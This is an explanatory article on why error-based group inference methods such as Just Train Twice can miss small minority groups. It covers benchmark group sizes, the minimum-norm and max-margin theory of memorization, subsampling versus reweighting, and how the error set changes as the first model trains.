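# How memorization of small minority groups hides them from error-based group inference

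## How are hidden groups inferred from a model's mistakes?

An image classifier learns from labelled examples and can come to rely on any feature that predicts the label. The core feature is the part of the input that determines the label wherever people use the model, such as the bird in a photograph of a bird. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in most training examples but not in general. For example, most photographs of ducks have water in the background, but some show a duck on a lawn. A classifier that relies on the shortcut can be right most of the time and still fail on nearly every example where the shortcut points to the wrong label.

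Error-based group inference methods try to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut when nobody has marked which training examples conflict with it. They train a first model, use its mistakes to identify likely conflicting examples, and then train a second model with extra weight on those examples. This can fail when a large first model memorizes a small number of unusual training examples, because they no longer show up as mistakes.

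### Groups, and the datasets researchers use

Most work on the problem uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, using birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of landbirds appear against a forest.

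A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut, so Waterbirds has four. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the sizes, which add up to 4,795 training images:

| Group | Training images | Share | Background matches the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Yes |
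| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | No |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | No |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Yes |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these images right, or 95%, but would get all 240 shortcut-conflicting images wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model is least accurate on. The background-only classifier's worst-group accuracy is zero. The test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so it has enough images from the rare groups to measure accuracy on them.

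Other datasets have the same structure:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the shortcut. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" in the second sentence are the shortcut, because they often accompany contradictions. The smallest group, pairs with a negation where the second sentence does follow, has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.
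- Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits in five classes, each with its own colour. In the version that Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use, colour matches class in 99.5% of the training images. The 20 groups where it does not match have about 13 images each.

### Just Train Twice

When every training example has a group label, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) can address the problem directly. It computes the average training loss within each group and minimizes the largest of these averages. Because it needs all those labels, researchers mostly use it as a performance ceiling when evaluating methods that don't need them.

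Just Train Twice (JTT) is the plainest of the methods that do without. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe it in four steps:

1. Train an identification model for a limited time *T* by standard training. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over all training examples.
2. Run this model over its own training data and collect every example that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
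3. Build a new training set in which each member of the error set appears a fixed number of times and every other example appears once.
4. Train the final model on the new set, again by standard training.

In symbols, with $\hat f_{\mathrm{id}}$ for the identification model, the error set is

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\mathrm{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

and the final model, with parameters $\theta$ and loss $\ell$, minimizes a weighted sum of losses over all *n* training examples:

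$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

The weight $w_i$ is $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ for an example in the error set and 1 for any other example. The upweight factor $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ is the number of repetitions. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues chose 60 passes through the data for the first model and an upweight factor of 100. They chose one pass and a factor of 50 on CelebA, and two passes and a factor of 6 on MultiNLI. They also tested the method on CivilComments, a set of online comments where the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity.

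Worst-group test accuracy in their 2021 experiments came out as follows:

| Method | Group labels on training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average JTT closed three quarters of the gap between standard training and group DRO. The price was about four points of average accuracy.

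Some later results for JTT are less favorable. LaBonte and colleagues list it at 85.6% on Waterbirds, 75.6% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI score is below the 69.2% they give for standard training with balanced classes, though that baseline had some extra data. Researchers still sort examples by a model's mistakes. In June 2026, Garg and colleagues reported 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA with a tree-shaped classifier. It sends each training example down an "easy" or a "hard" branch depending on whether the model got it right, and the method uses no group labels at all.

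JTT does use some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose its training time, upweight factor and regularization (which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely) by checking worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with known groups. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularization and longer training, and networks also memorize under these conditions.

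### What the error set contains

Two numbers describe how well an error set captures a group. Recall is the share of the group that is in the error set. Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the group. Liu and colleagues computed both for the group on which standard training does worst:

| Measure | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.5% | 94.7% | 67.1% | 96.9% |
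| Precision | 19.1% | 9.4% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Group's share of training data | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

For Waterbirds, these percentages mean that the error set has roughly 260 images and includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Repeating each image in the error set 100 times raises the share of waterbirds on land in the final model's training data from about 1% to about 16%.

Most of the other images in that error set are waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. The breakdown by group implies that they make up about half of the set, and that the set caught only a little over a third of the landbirds on water. Liu and colleagues attribute the large share of waterbirds on water to the scarcity of waterbirds in general, which make up 23% of the training data. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing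 every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it by less than a point. The mix of groups therefore matters much more than the particular images, which is good evidence that JTT works by inferring groups and not by finding individually instructive examples.

### Two conditions on the first model

Mistakes reveal groups only if the identification model classifies shortcut-following examples correctly and shortcut-conflicting ones incorrectly. These errors must occur on the training data, because JTT uses training errors.

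Garg and colleagues work out the ideal case. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples that follow the shortcut, and suppose the model's prediction agrees with the shortcut with probability $1-\epsilon$, whichever group the example is in. The model then errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the shortcut-following examples and on a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the conflicting ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of the error set that conflicts with the shortcut is

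$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority examples make up about 72% of the error set, compared with 5% of the training data. Their share of the Waterbirds error set in JTT was lower, at a bit under half, because the first model also misclassified many waterbirds on water.

Errors on examples that follow the shortcut dilute the error set, and wrong labels often cause them. If a landbird in a forest is labeled "waterbird", a model that relies on the background predicts "landbird" and is marked wrong, just as it is for a real waterbird in a forest. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, regard wrong labels as the main danger for all methods that infer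 groups from errors. They add that even with clean labels, the selected examples vary with the model and the course of its training.

Dilution still leaves some signal, but the second condition can fail completely. Training lowers the loss on every example, including the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds, and an overparameterized network has enough capacity to fit all of its training examples, even arbitrary ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites networks that exceed 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, even when the labels are completely random. Such a network can easily fit the 56 waterbirds shown in a forest.

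Sagawa and colleagues measured what happens when standard training runs to convergence with ordinary settings:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Test data | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |

The test score for Waterbirds is lower than the 72.6% given earlier because Liu and colleagues tuned their standard model, and chose when to stop training it, to favor its worst group. These models do badly on new images where the shortcut misleads, but they make almost no errors on training images of the same kind. An error set drawn from the training images would contain none of the 56 waterbirds on land for the Waterbirds model, and at most two of the 1,387 blond men for the CelebA model.

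The calculation above also shows how the signal fades as training error approaches zero, once the two error rates can differ. If the error rate on shortcut-following examples stays at 2% while the rate on conflicting examples falls from 98% to 10%, recall drops to 10% and precision drops from 72% to about 21%. When both rates reach zero, the error set is empty. Every weight in JTT's objective is then 1, so the objective is the ordinary sum of losses over all examples, and the final model is a standard model that took twice the work. Liu and colleagues limit the first model's training time to prevent this.

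### What counts as memorization

In everyday use, "memorized" often just means "fitted". That is too loose here, because a network can also fit a waterbird on land by having learned what waterbirds look like. The distinction needs a second measurement: how the model would have done on the example without training on it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a definition that Feldman had introduced the year before. Let $p_i^{\mathrm{in}}$ be the probability that a model labels example *i* correctly after training on the whole dataset. Let $p_i^{\mathrm{out}}$ be the same probability when the training procedure is unchanged but example *i* is missing from the data. The memorization value of the example is the difference:

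$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = p_i^{\mathrm{in}} - p_i^{\mathrm{out}}.$$

Both terms are probabilities because training is partly random, for example in the network's starting weights. The second term is the accuracy of the held-out prediction, which is the prediction a model makes on an example left out of its training data.

If networks trained on a picture of a duck in a bamboo forest always label it correctly, and networks trained without it label it correctly 10% of the time, the picture's memorization value is 0.9. If the networks trained without it were right 95% of the time, the value would be 0.05, and it would be fair to say that they had learned a rule that covers the duck. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the value exceeds a fixed level such as 0.5.

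Measuring memorization separately for each example would take a lot of computation, since each one would need its own set of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or higher. These were a mixture of atypical images, outliers and mislabeled examples.

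A rougher method estimates memorization for whole groups. Feldman shows that memorization, averaged over a dataset, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. Applying the same reasoning to the worst groups in the 2019 experiments gives an average of about 0.4 for Waterbirds and 0.6 for CelebA. By this estimate, the Waterbirds network would have classified more than half of its worst group correctly without memorization, and it got the rest right by memorizing them.

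*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines memorization at the group level, as high accuracy on minority examples in training that does not carry over to the test set. The amount of memorization can vary considerably. The paper's Waterbirds network correctly classified 69.6% of waterbirds on land in training and 57.0% in testing. For landbirds on water, the figures were 47.8% and 35.7%. Its error set would still have contained many minority examples, although it had the same architecture as the network that fitted all 56 waterbirds on land.

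Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that large networks tend to rely on the shortcut and memorize a few exceptions because this takes less memorizing than relying on the core feature. If a network had learned the core feature, an empty error set would be harmless, because no failing group would be left to find. But JTT checks only whether the trained model classifies an example correctly, which is the first term of the definition. A duck that the network recognizes by its bill and a duck that it has memorized both pass that check, so neither enters the error set.

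## Why do networks memorize the examples that break a shortcut?

During training, a network usually fits the shortcut first. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds. Every few passes through the training data, they recorded its average output for landbirds on land when given the whole image, only the bird, and only the background. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird.

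They also prove a version of this for a simplified model of network training. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples that follow the shortcut, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. If

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

then for some time after training starts, the expected loss is below $\log 2$ on every example that follows the shortcut and above $\log 2$ on every example that conflicts with it. A model that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of exactly $\log 2$, so the model starts out worse than a coin flip on the conflicting examples. In Waterbirds $\alpha$ is 0.95, and the condition holds if the background is about 11% stronger than the bird. If half the examples conflicted with the shortcut, the left side would be zero and the condition could never hold. The proof gives no estimate of how long this early period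 lasts.

Once a network has learned the shortcut, most of the remaining loss comes from the examples that conflict with it. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to whichever label the background suggests. Its loss is about 0.01 on each of the 4,555 Waterbirds images that follow the shortcut and about 4.6 on each of the 240 that don't. Those 240 images account for 96% of the total loss.

Further training can remove this loss by strengthening the core feature until the bird outweighs the background, or by tying the correct label to details of single images, such as the shape of one branch. Both bring the training loss to zero, but only the core feature helps with new photographs. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes memorization as the usual outcome, in which the network fits each conflicting example through a configuration specific to that example.

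### The minimum-norm argument

In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues explain this outcome with a linear classifier simple enough to analyze exactly. The label $y$ and the shortcut value $a$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and every example has three kinds of features:

- One core feature, $x_{\mathrm{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2)$, which is the label plus random error.
- One shortcut feature, $x_{\mathrm{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\mathrm{spu}}^2)$, which is the shortcut value plus random error.
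- $N$ noise features, $x_{\mathrm{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2}{N} I_N)$, which have nothing to do with the label.

The noise features represent the details of single images. When $N$ is much larger than the number of training examples, any two examples have almost perpendicular noise vectors, each with a squared length of about $\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2$. Adding a multiple $\alpha_i$ of one example's noise vector to the classifier's weights therefore changes that example's score and barely affects the others. Sagawa and colleagues count an example as memorized when the size of $\alpha_i$ exceeds a threshold. This fits the definition by held-out prediction, since such a weight can only arise if the example was in the training data.

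With so many noise features, many different classifiers fit all the training data. Gradient descent on the unregularized logistic loss converges to a particular one, up to scale. This is the minimum-norm separator:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

The margin $y_i(w \cdot x_i)$ is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The trained classifier relies on whichever feature allows a smaller norm for $w$.

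Raising one example's margin by $c$ through memorization means adding $c/\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2$ times its noise vector to the weights, which increases their squared norm by $c^2/\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2$. The noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so these increases add up, and the squared norm grows in proportion to the number of memorized examples.

Sagawa and colleagues then compare two extreme kinds of classifier. Their Proposition 1 is about classifiers that ignore the core feature. At least one of these fits the training data with

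$$\|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. A fixed weight $\gamma_1$ on the shortcut is enough to fit the whole majority. The same weight pushes every minority example to the wrong side, so the classifier has to memorize all of them.

Proposition 2 is about classifiers that ignore the shortcut. All of those that fit the training data have

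$$\|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2},$$

where $n$ is the total number of training examples. The core feature is noisy, so it misplaces a constant share of the majority as well as the minority. The number of examples to memorize therefore grows with the whole dataset. If the minority is a small enough part of the data, the shortcut gives the smaller norm.

Theorem 1 extends the comparison to classifiers that mix the two features. It has five conditions:

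- The majority fraction is at least $1 - \tfrac{1}{2001}$, which means 2,000 or more shortcut-following examples for each conflicting one.
- There are at least 100 minority examples.
- $\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2 \ge 1$.
- $\sigma_{\mathrm{spu}}^2 \le \dfrac{1}{16 \log(100\, n_{\mathrm{maj}})}$, where $n_{\mathrm{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples.
- $\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2 \le n_{\mathrm{maj}}/600^2$, which keeps memorization expensive compared with the fixed cost $\gamma_1^2$.

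Under these conditions, once $N$ is large enough, the classifier's worst-group test error is at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. With no noise features, however, a classifier trained with equal total weight on each group has a worst-group error below 1/4 when the majority fraction is exactly $1 - \tfrac{1}{2001}$, $\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2 = 1$, the shortcut has no error and the groups are very large.

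The standard datasets are far from meeting these conditions, which require at least 200,000 majority examples. Waterbirds has only 19 shortcut-following images for each conflicting one. The conditions also exclude groups with only a handful of examples, although a model that uses the shortcut should then have even less to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues still found the same pattern in simulations with milder settings. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

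### An illustration with Waterbirds

This illustrative example ignores margins and counts only the examples that a feature puts on the wrong side of the boundary. Suppose the core feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1 unit on the correct side. It then misplaces about 16% of examples, because a normal variable falls more than one standard deviation below its mean about that often. Suppose also that the shortcut feature always shows the background correctly.

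| Training data | Images | To memorize if the model uses the core feature | To memorize if it uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Waterbirds | 4,795 | about 760 | 240 |
| Balanced subset, 56 images per group | 224 | about 36 | 112 |

On the full dataset, relying on the background takes less than a third as much memorizing as relying on the bird. In the balanced subset, half of the images conflict with the shortcut, so relying on the bird takes less memorizing. The two features require equal memorizing when about 16% of the images conflict. Reaching that share in Waterbirds would mean keeping only about 1,270 of the 4,555 images that follow the shortcut.

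### Why subsampling works where reweighting does not

Sagawa and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing subsampling with reweighting, both of which need group labels. Subsampling discards random examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest, which left under 5% of the training data in both Waterbirds and CelebA. Reweighting keeps all the data and scales each example's loss so that every group counts equally.

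On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group test error of 15.1%. Large networks trained with reweighting had worst-group errors above 60%, and the smallest reweighted network did best, at 25.6%. The subsampled network's average error was 11.1%, slightly lower than that small network's 11.3%.

The difference between reweighting and subsampling follows from the minimum-norm problem. Its constraints require every training example to have a margin of at least 1, and the loss weights do not appear in them. Reweighting therefore changes neither the solution nor the number of images to memorize, which stays at 240 under the shortcut and 760 under the core feature. Subsampling removes constraints, mostly from the majority, so a model that uses the core feature has fewer examples to memorize.

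The same conclusion follows from the logistic loss, which is close to $e^{-m}$ for a large margin $m$. Multiplying the loss by 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\log 100$, or about 4.6. This offset matters early in training, but once the model fits every example, the margins grow without limit and the offset makes less and less difference. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 100 points in two dimensions. Reducing the weight of some points changed the path of training, but the classifier still ended up at the max-margin solution, which is the minimum-norm separator rescaled.

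*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports a similar result on a toy problem. Subsampling led the model to learn the core feature, while reweighting worked only with careful early stopping, because worst-group accuracy fell during training. JTT's second step is also reweighting, since it repeats the images in the error set. If the final model trains until it fits every training example, even a perfect error set should do little to stop it from relying on the shortcut.

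Subsampling can hurt worst-group accuracy when it balances classes instead of groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced classes, which requires no group labels, and fine-tuned pretrained networks until their training loss was close to zero. Giving the smaller class more weight, or sampling it more often, made worst-group accuracy collapse over long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments. Discarding examples from the larger class worked better on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where the larger class is landbirds. Cutting that class by a factor of 3.3 also shrinks the group of landbirds on water from 184 images to about 56.

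### What happens when memorization is impossible

Bayat and colleagues ask whether standard training would find the core feature if the model had no way to memorize examples. The inputs to their linear model contain a core feature, a shortcut and noise specific to each example. A factor $\gamma$ scales up the shortcut, so gradient descent learns it faster. In their simulation, $\gamma$ was 5 and the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training examples.

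Without example-specific noise, the model first learned the shortcut and classified the majority correctly. It then shifted toward the core feature until it also classified new minority examples correctly. With noise, training began the same way, but the model used the noise to memorize the minority examples. The training loss reached zero, the shift toward the core feature stopped too early, and the model failed on new minority examples.

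Their Theorem 2.2 makes this precise. It assumes that the number of training examples $n$ goes to infinity, that the regularization strength $\lambda$ goes to zero slowly enough for $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ to go to infinity, and that the shortcut agrees with the label in more than 50.1% of the training data. The classifier then fits all of its training examples, and its predictions on new examples depend on the noise:

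- **No example-specific noise** ($\sigma_\epsilon \to 0$): the probability that the prediction equals the true label goes to 1.
- **Example-specific noise** ($\sigma_\epsilon$ stays above some positive value): the probability that the prediction equals the shortcut value goes to 1. This also requires $d \gg \log n$ and $\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of noise features and $m$ is the number of majority examples.

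The requirement on $d$ makes the noise vectors nearly perpendicular, and the requirement on $\gamma$ ensures that gradient descent learns the shortcut fastest.

The main step of the proof is short. For a minority example in the training data, the model's score in favor of the correct label is approximately

$$(w_{\mathrm{core}} - \gamma w_{\mathrm{spu}}) + \sigma_\epsilon^2\, d\, E,$$

where $E$ is a positive number that measures how strongly the solution depends on each minority example. The part in brackets applies to new minority examples too. The other part comes from memorization and exists only for examples in the training data. Since the classifier fits its training data, the sum must be positive. Without noise the memorization term is zero, so the bracket itself has to be positive, and the core feature outweighs the shortcut. With noise, the memorization term can make the sum positive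 while the bracket is negative, and the classifier then gets new minority examples wrong.

Bayat and colleagues show that the bracket is negative using a theorem from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The theorem also fills a gap in the minimum-norm argument, in which Sagawa and colleagues assume that the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. That assumption is doubtful for Waterbirds, where a person can usually identify the bird. In the model of Puli and colleagues, the core feature is perfect, so relying on it requires no memorizing. The shortcut's advantage is instead that its values are $B$ times larger.

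A rough calculation shows why this can be enough. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its squared norm is 1. One that uses only the shortcut needs a weight of $1/B$ and must also raise the margin of each of the $k$ conflicting examples by 2. Each increase adds $4/d$ to the squared norm, because the noise vectors here have a squared length of about $d$. With illustrative values of $B = 10$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 240$, and ignoring any overlap between noise vectors, the total is $0.01 + 0.096$, or about a tenth of the core-feature classifier's squared norm.

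Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature whenever the training set is large enough, $k$ is less than a tenth of its size, $d$ is at least a constant times $k\log(3n)$, and $B$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$. They also trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features, which is too few for the model to be overparameterized. It classified all the training data correctly, but only about 30% of new conflicting examples. To memorize the exceptions, a model needs enough example-specific detail to fit them, but it doesn't need to be able to fit arbitrary labels for all its data.

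The noise-free half of Bayat and colleagues' theorem applies only when the core feature alone can classify all of the training data. If the core feature misclassifies 16% of examples and memorization is impossible, a model that minimizes average loss will still tend to rely on the shortcut, which misclassifies only 5%. A model that cannot memorize may therefore be no fairer to the minority, but its mistakes on the training data remain visible, and error-based group inference depends on those mistakes.

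Memorization also doesn't always displace learning. In a separate regression task with noisy targets, Bayat and colleagues varied the size of the example-specific features. When these features had a standard deviation of 0.0001, the model learned the true function and memorized only the errors in the targets. At 0.001, it relied on them so heavily that it learned the function only in part. This agrees with the cost formula above, in which making these features ten times larger reduces the cost of memorizing by a factor of 100.

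### Evidence from trained networks

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues varied model size. On CelebA, they trained a ResNet-10 and increased its width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and trained a linear classifier on those. They used reweighting for all of these models.

| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
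|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as models grew, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have chosen the large models. Two checks on simulated data link the damage to the shortcut. Large models had the lowest worst-group error when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise or made the groups equal in size.

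Later results still show a gap between training and test accuracy. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA and found a large gap for blond men, with worst-group test accuracy levelling off at around 45%. In August 2026, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* reported a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% for standard training on Waterbirds.

This gap describes whole groups, while a self-influence score describes a single example and is close to the memorization value defined earlier. Bayat and colleagues estimated these scores for Waterbirds with TRAK, which avoids retraining the network for every image. After standard training, the minority groups had higher scores than the majority groups.

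Rarity could explain some of this, since a network has few similar images to learn from when it sees a waterbird on land. But the scores also depended on how the network was trained, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. On the same images, group DRO lowered the scores for waterbirds on land, and a method that Bayat and colleagues designed to discourage memorization lowered them further.

Nanfack and Belilovsky looked for memorization inside the network by removing neurons. They took 100 blond men, a minority group in CelebA, and 100 examples from the dataset's other groups. For each example, they removed neurons one at a time until the network changed its prediction, choosing neurons whose removal would do little harm to predictions on a reference batch. The predictions for the blond men changed after far fewer removals.

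A simpler possible explanation for this result is that the network is less confident about minority examples, so almost any damage to it changes how it classifies them. That explanation is harder to apply to a further test, in which Nanfack and Belilovsky removed the neurons they had found for each minority example and measured accuracy on new images. Worst-group test accuracy rose in about 75% of cases. If the neurons had encoded general information about blond hair, removing them should have lowered that accuracy.

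The next experiment used a network in which each example had its own fixed set of neurons in one layer, alongside neurons shared by all examples. With all neurons active, worst-group test accuracy on CelebA was about 45%, as in standard training. Switching off the example-specific neurons raised it to about 80%. This is the most direct evidence that memorization harms the minority group, because both figures come from the same trained network.

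You et al. ran a similar test on Waterbirds. They switched off the one, two or three neurons with the largest gradients for each group and measured the change in training accuracy. It changed by up to 11.96 percentage points on the minority groups and at most 2.15 points on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, which suggests that these neurons mattered mainly for fitting the training images.

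That evidence is weaker for complete memorization, because the network, mentioned earlier, had fitted only part of each minority group, although it classified about 97% of each majority group correctly. Many minority images were probably close to the decision boundary, where small changes to the network have the largest effect. The experiment shows that a few neurons can matter a great deal to a partly fitted minority group, but not how a network stores a group it has fitted completely.

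### Do larger networks make it worse?

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) dispute the idea that larger networks harm worst-group performance. They used standard training on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two CelebA tasks, and varied the depth and width of several architectures. Larger networks never did clearly worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer ResNet had about 18% less worst-group error than an 18-layer one. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size.

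The conflict with Sagawa and colleagues is smaller than it looks. In their 2020 experiments, width did harm under reweighting, where small models did well and larger ones had room to do worse. Under standard training, they also found no clear effect of size, because every model did badly. Worst-group test error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, whether or not the model could fit all its training data. Pham and colleagues repeated that setup and got similar results. The disagreement is over whether large pretrained networks avoid the problem, and the 2021 results show that size can help.

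The theory is mixed too. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) prove that larger models do better on the minority in a type of regression that resembles a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. They find the opposite in an ordinary linear model with little noise. Their groups differ in how the output depends on the input, and no feature acts as a shortcut, so neither result directly tests the minimum-norm argument.

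Experiments by LaBonte and colleagues in 2024 suggest that the effect of model size depends on how the networks are trained. With a suitable method of balancing the classes, larger pretrained networks gained up to 12 points of worst-group accuracy, even among those that fitted all their training data. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger networks did no better or did worse. One explanation that fits the norm argument is that better pretraining makes the core feature easier to use, so networks that rely on it have less to memorize.

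However, better test accuracy does little to help methods that use training errors. Pham and colleagues trained their networks until the networks classified almost all of the training data correctly. A large pretrained network may recognize more of the waterbirds on land and memorize fewer, but the ones it memorizes are still missing from its error set.

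## What happens to the error set as the identification model keeps training?

Two error rates determine how useful the error set is at any point in training. Let $p$ be the minority's share of the training data, $m$ the fraction of the minority that the identification model currently misclassifies, and $e$ the fraction of all other examples that it misclassifies. The recall of the error set is then $m$, and its precision is

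$$\text{precision} = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)e}.$$

The numerator is the minority's errors and the denominator is all errors, both as shares of the training set. Dividing minority errors by other errors gives

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m}{e},$$

so for a given minority, precision depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. In Waterbirds, 5% of the images conflict with the shortcut, and they make up half of the error set only when $m$ is 19 times as large as $e$. For the waterbirds on land alone, the ratio would have to be about 85.

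If training stops too early, the model still misclassifies many majority examples, and because the majority is so large, even a modest $e$ fills the error set with them. If training goes on too long, $m$ falls to zero and the minority disappears from the set. The table below applies invented error rates to the 240 conflicting and 4,555 other images in Waterbirds. The last column is the minority's share of the final model's training data when each error appears 100 times.

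| Point in training | $m$ | $e$ | Minority errors | Other errors | Precision | Minority share for final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 120 | 2,278 | 5% | 5% |
| Too early | 90% | 15% | 216 | 683 | 24% | 23% |
| Useful window | 90% | 2% | 216 | 91 | 70% | 61% |
| Late | 20% | 0.5% | 48 | 23 | 68% | 42% |
| Everything fitted | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 5% |

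Between the third and fourth rows, precision barely changes while recall drops from 90% to 20%. Precision can therefore stay high while the error set loses most of the minority. The 192 conflicting images left outside the set get no extra weight.

The 2026 theorem from Garg and colleagues is the special case $m = 1-\epsilon$ and $e = \epsilon$. Its assumption forces the two error rates to add up to 100%, which is plausible early in training. The assumption fails once the network has memorized its exceptions, because both rates are then zero.

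In Garg and colleagues' experiments, Colored MNIST fits the assumption well. After two passes through the training data, the first stage of their classifier had 20.7% test accuracy. A model that used only colour would score about 20%, because the test colours carry no information about the five classes. A second task, separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9, doesn't fit the assumption well. Only 234 of its 43,542 images show the digit 8, yet the first stage already classified many of them correctly after three passes. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by difficulty fails when the minority is easy to learn.

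### Why there is a useful window

The window exists because the model stops making errors on the two kinds of examples at different times. In the experiments in *Learning from Failure* (2020), the loss on examples that follow the shortcut quickly fell to zero. The loss on examples that conflict with it rose at first, as one would expect while the model grows more confident in the shortcut, and began to fall only when the other loss was close to zero. When the misleading feature was harder to learn than the task itself, the two losses were almost indistinguishable, so there was no window.

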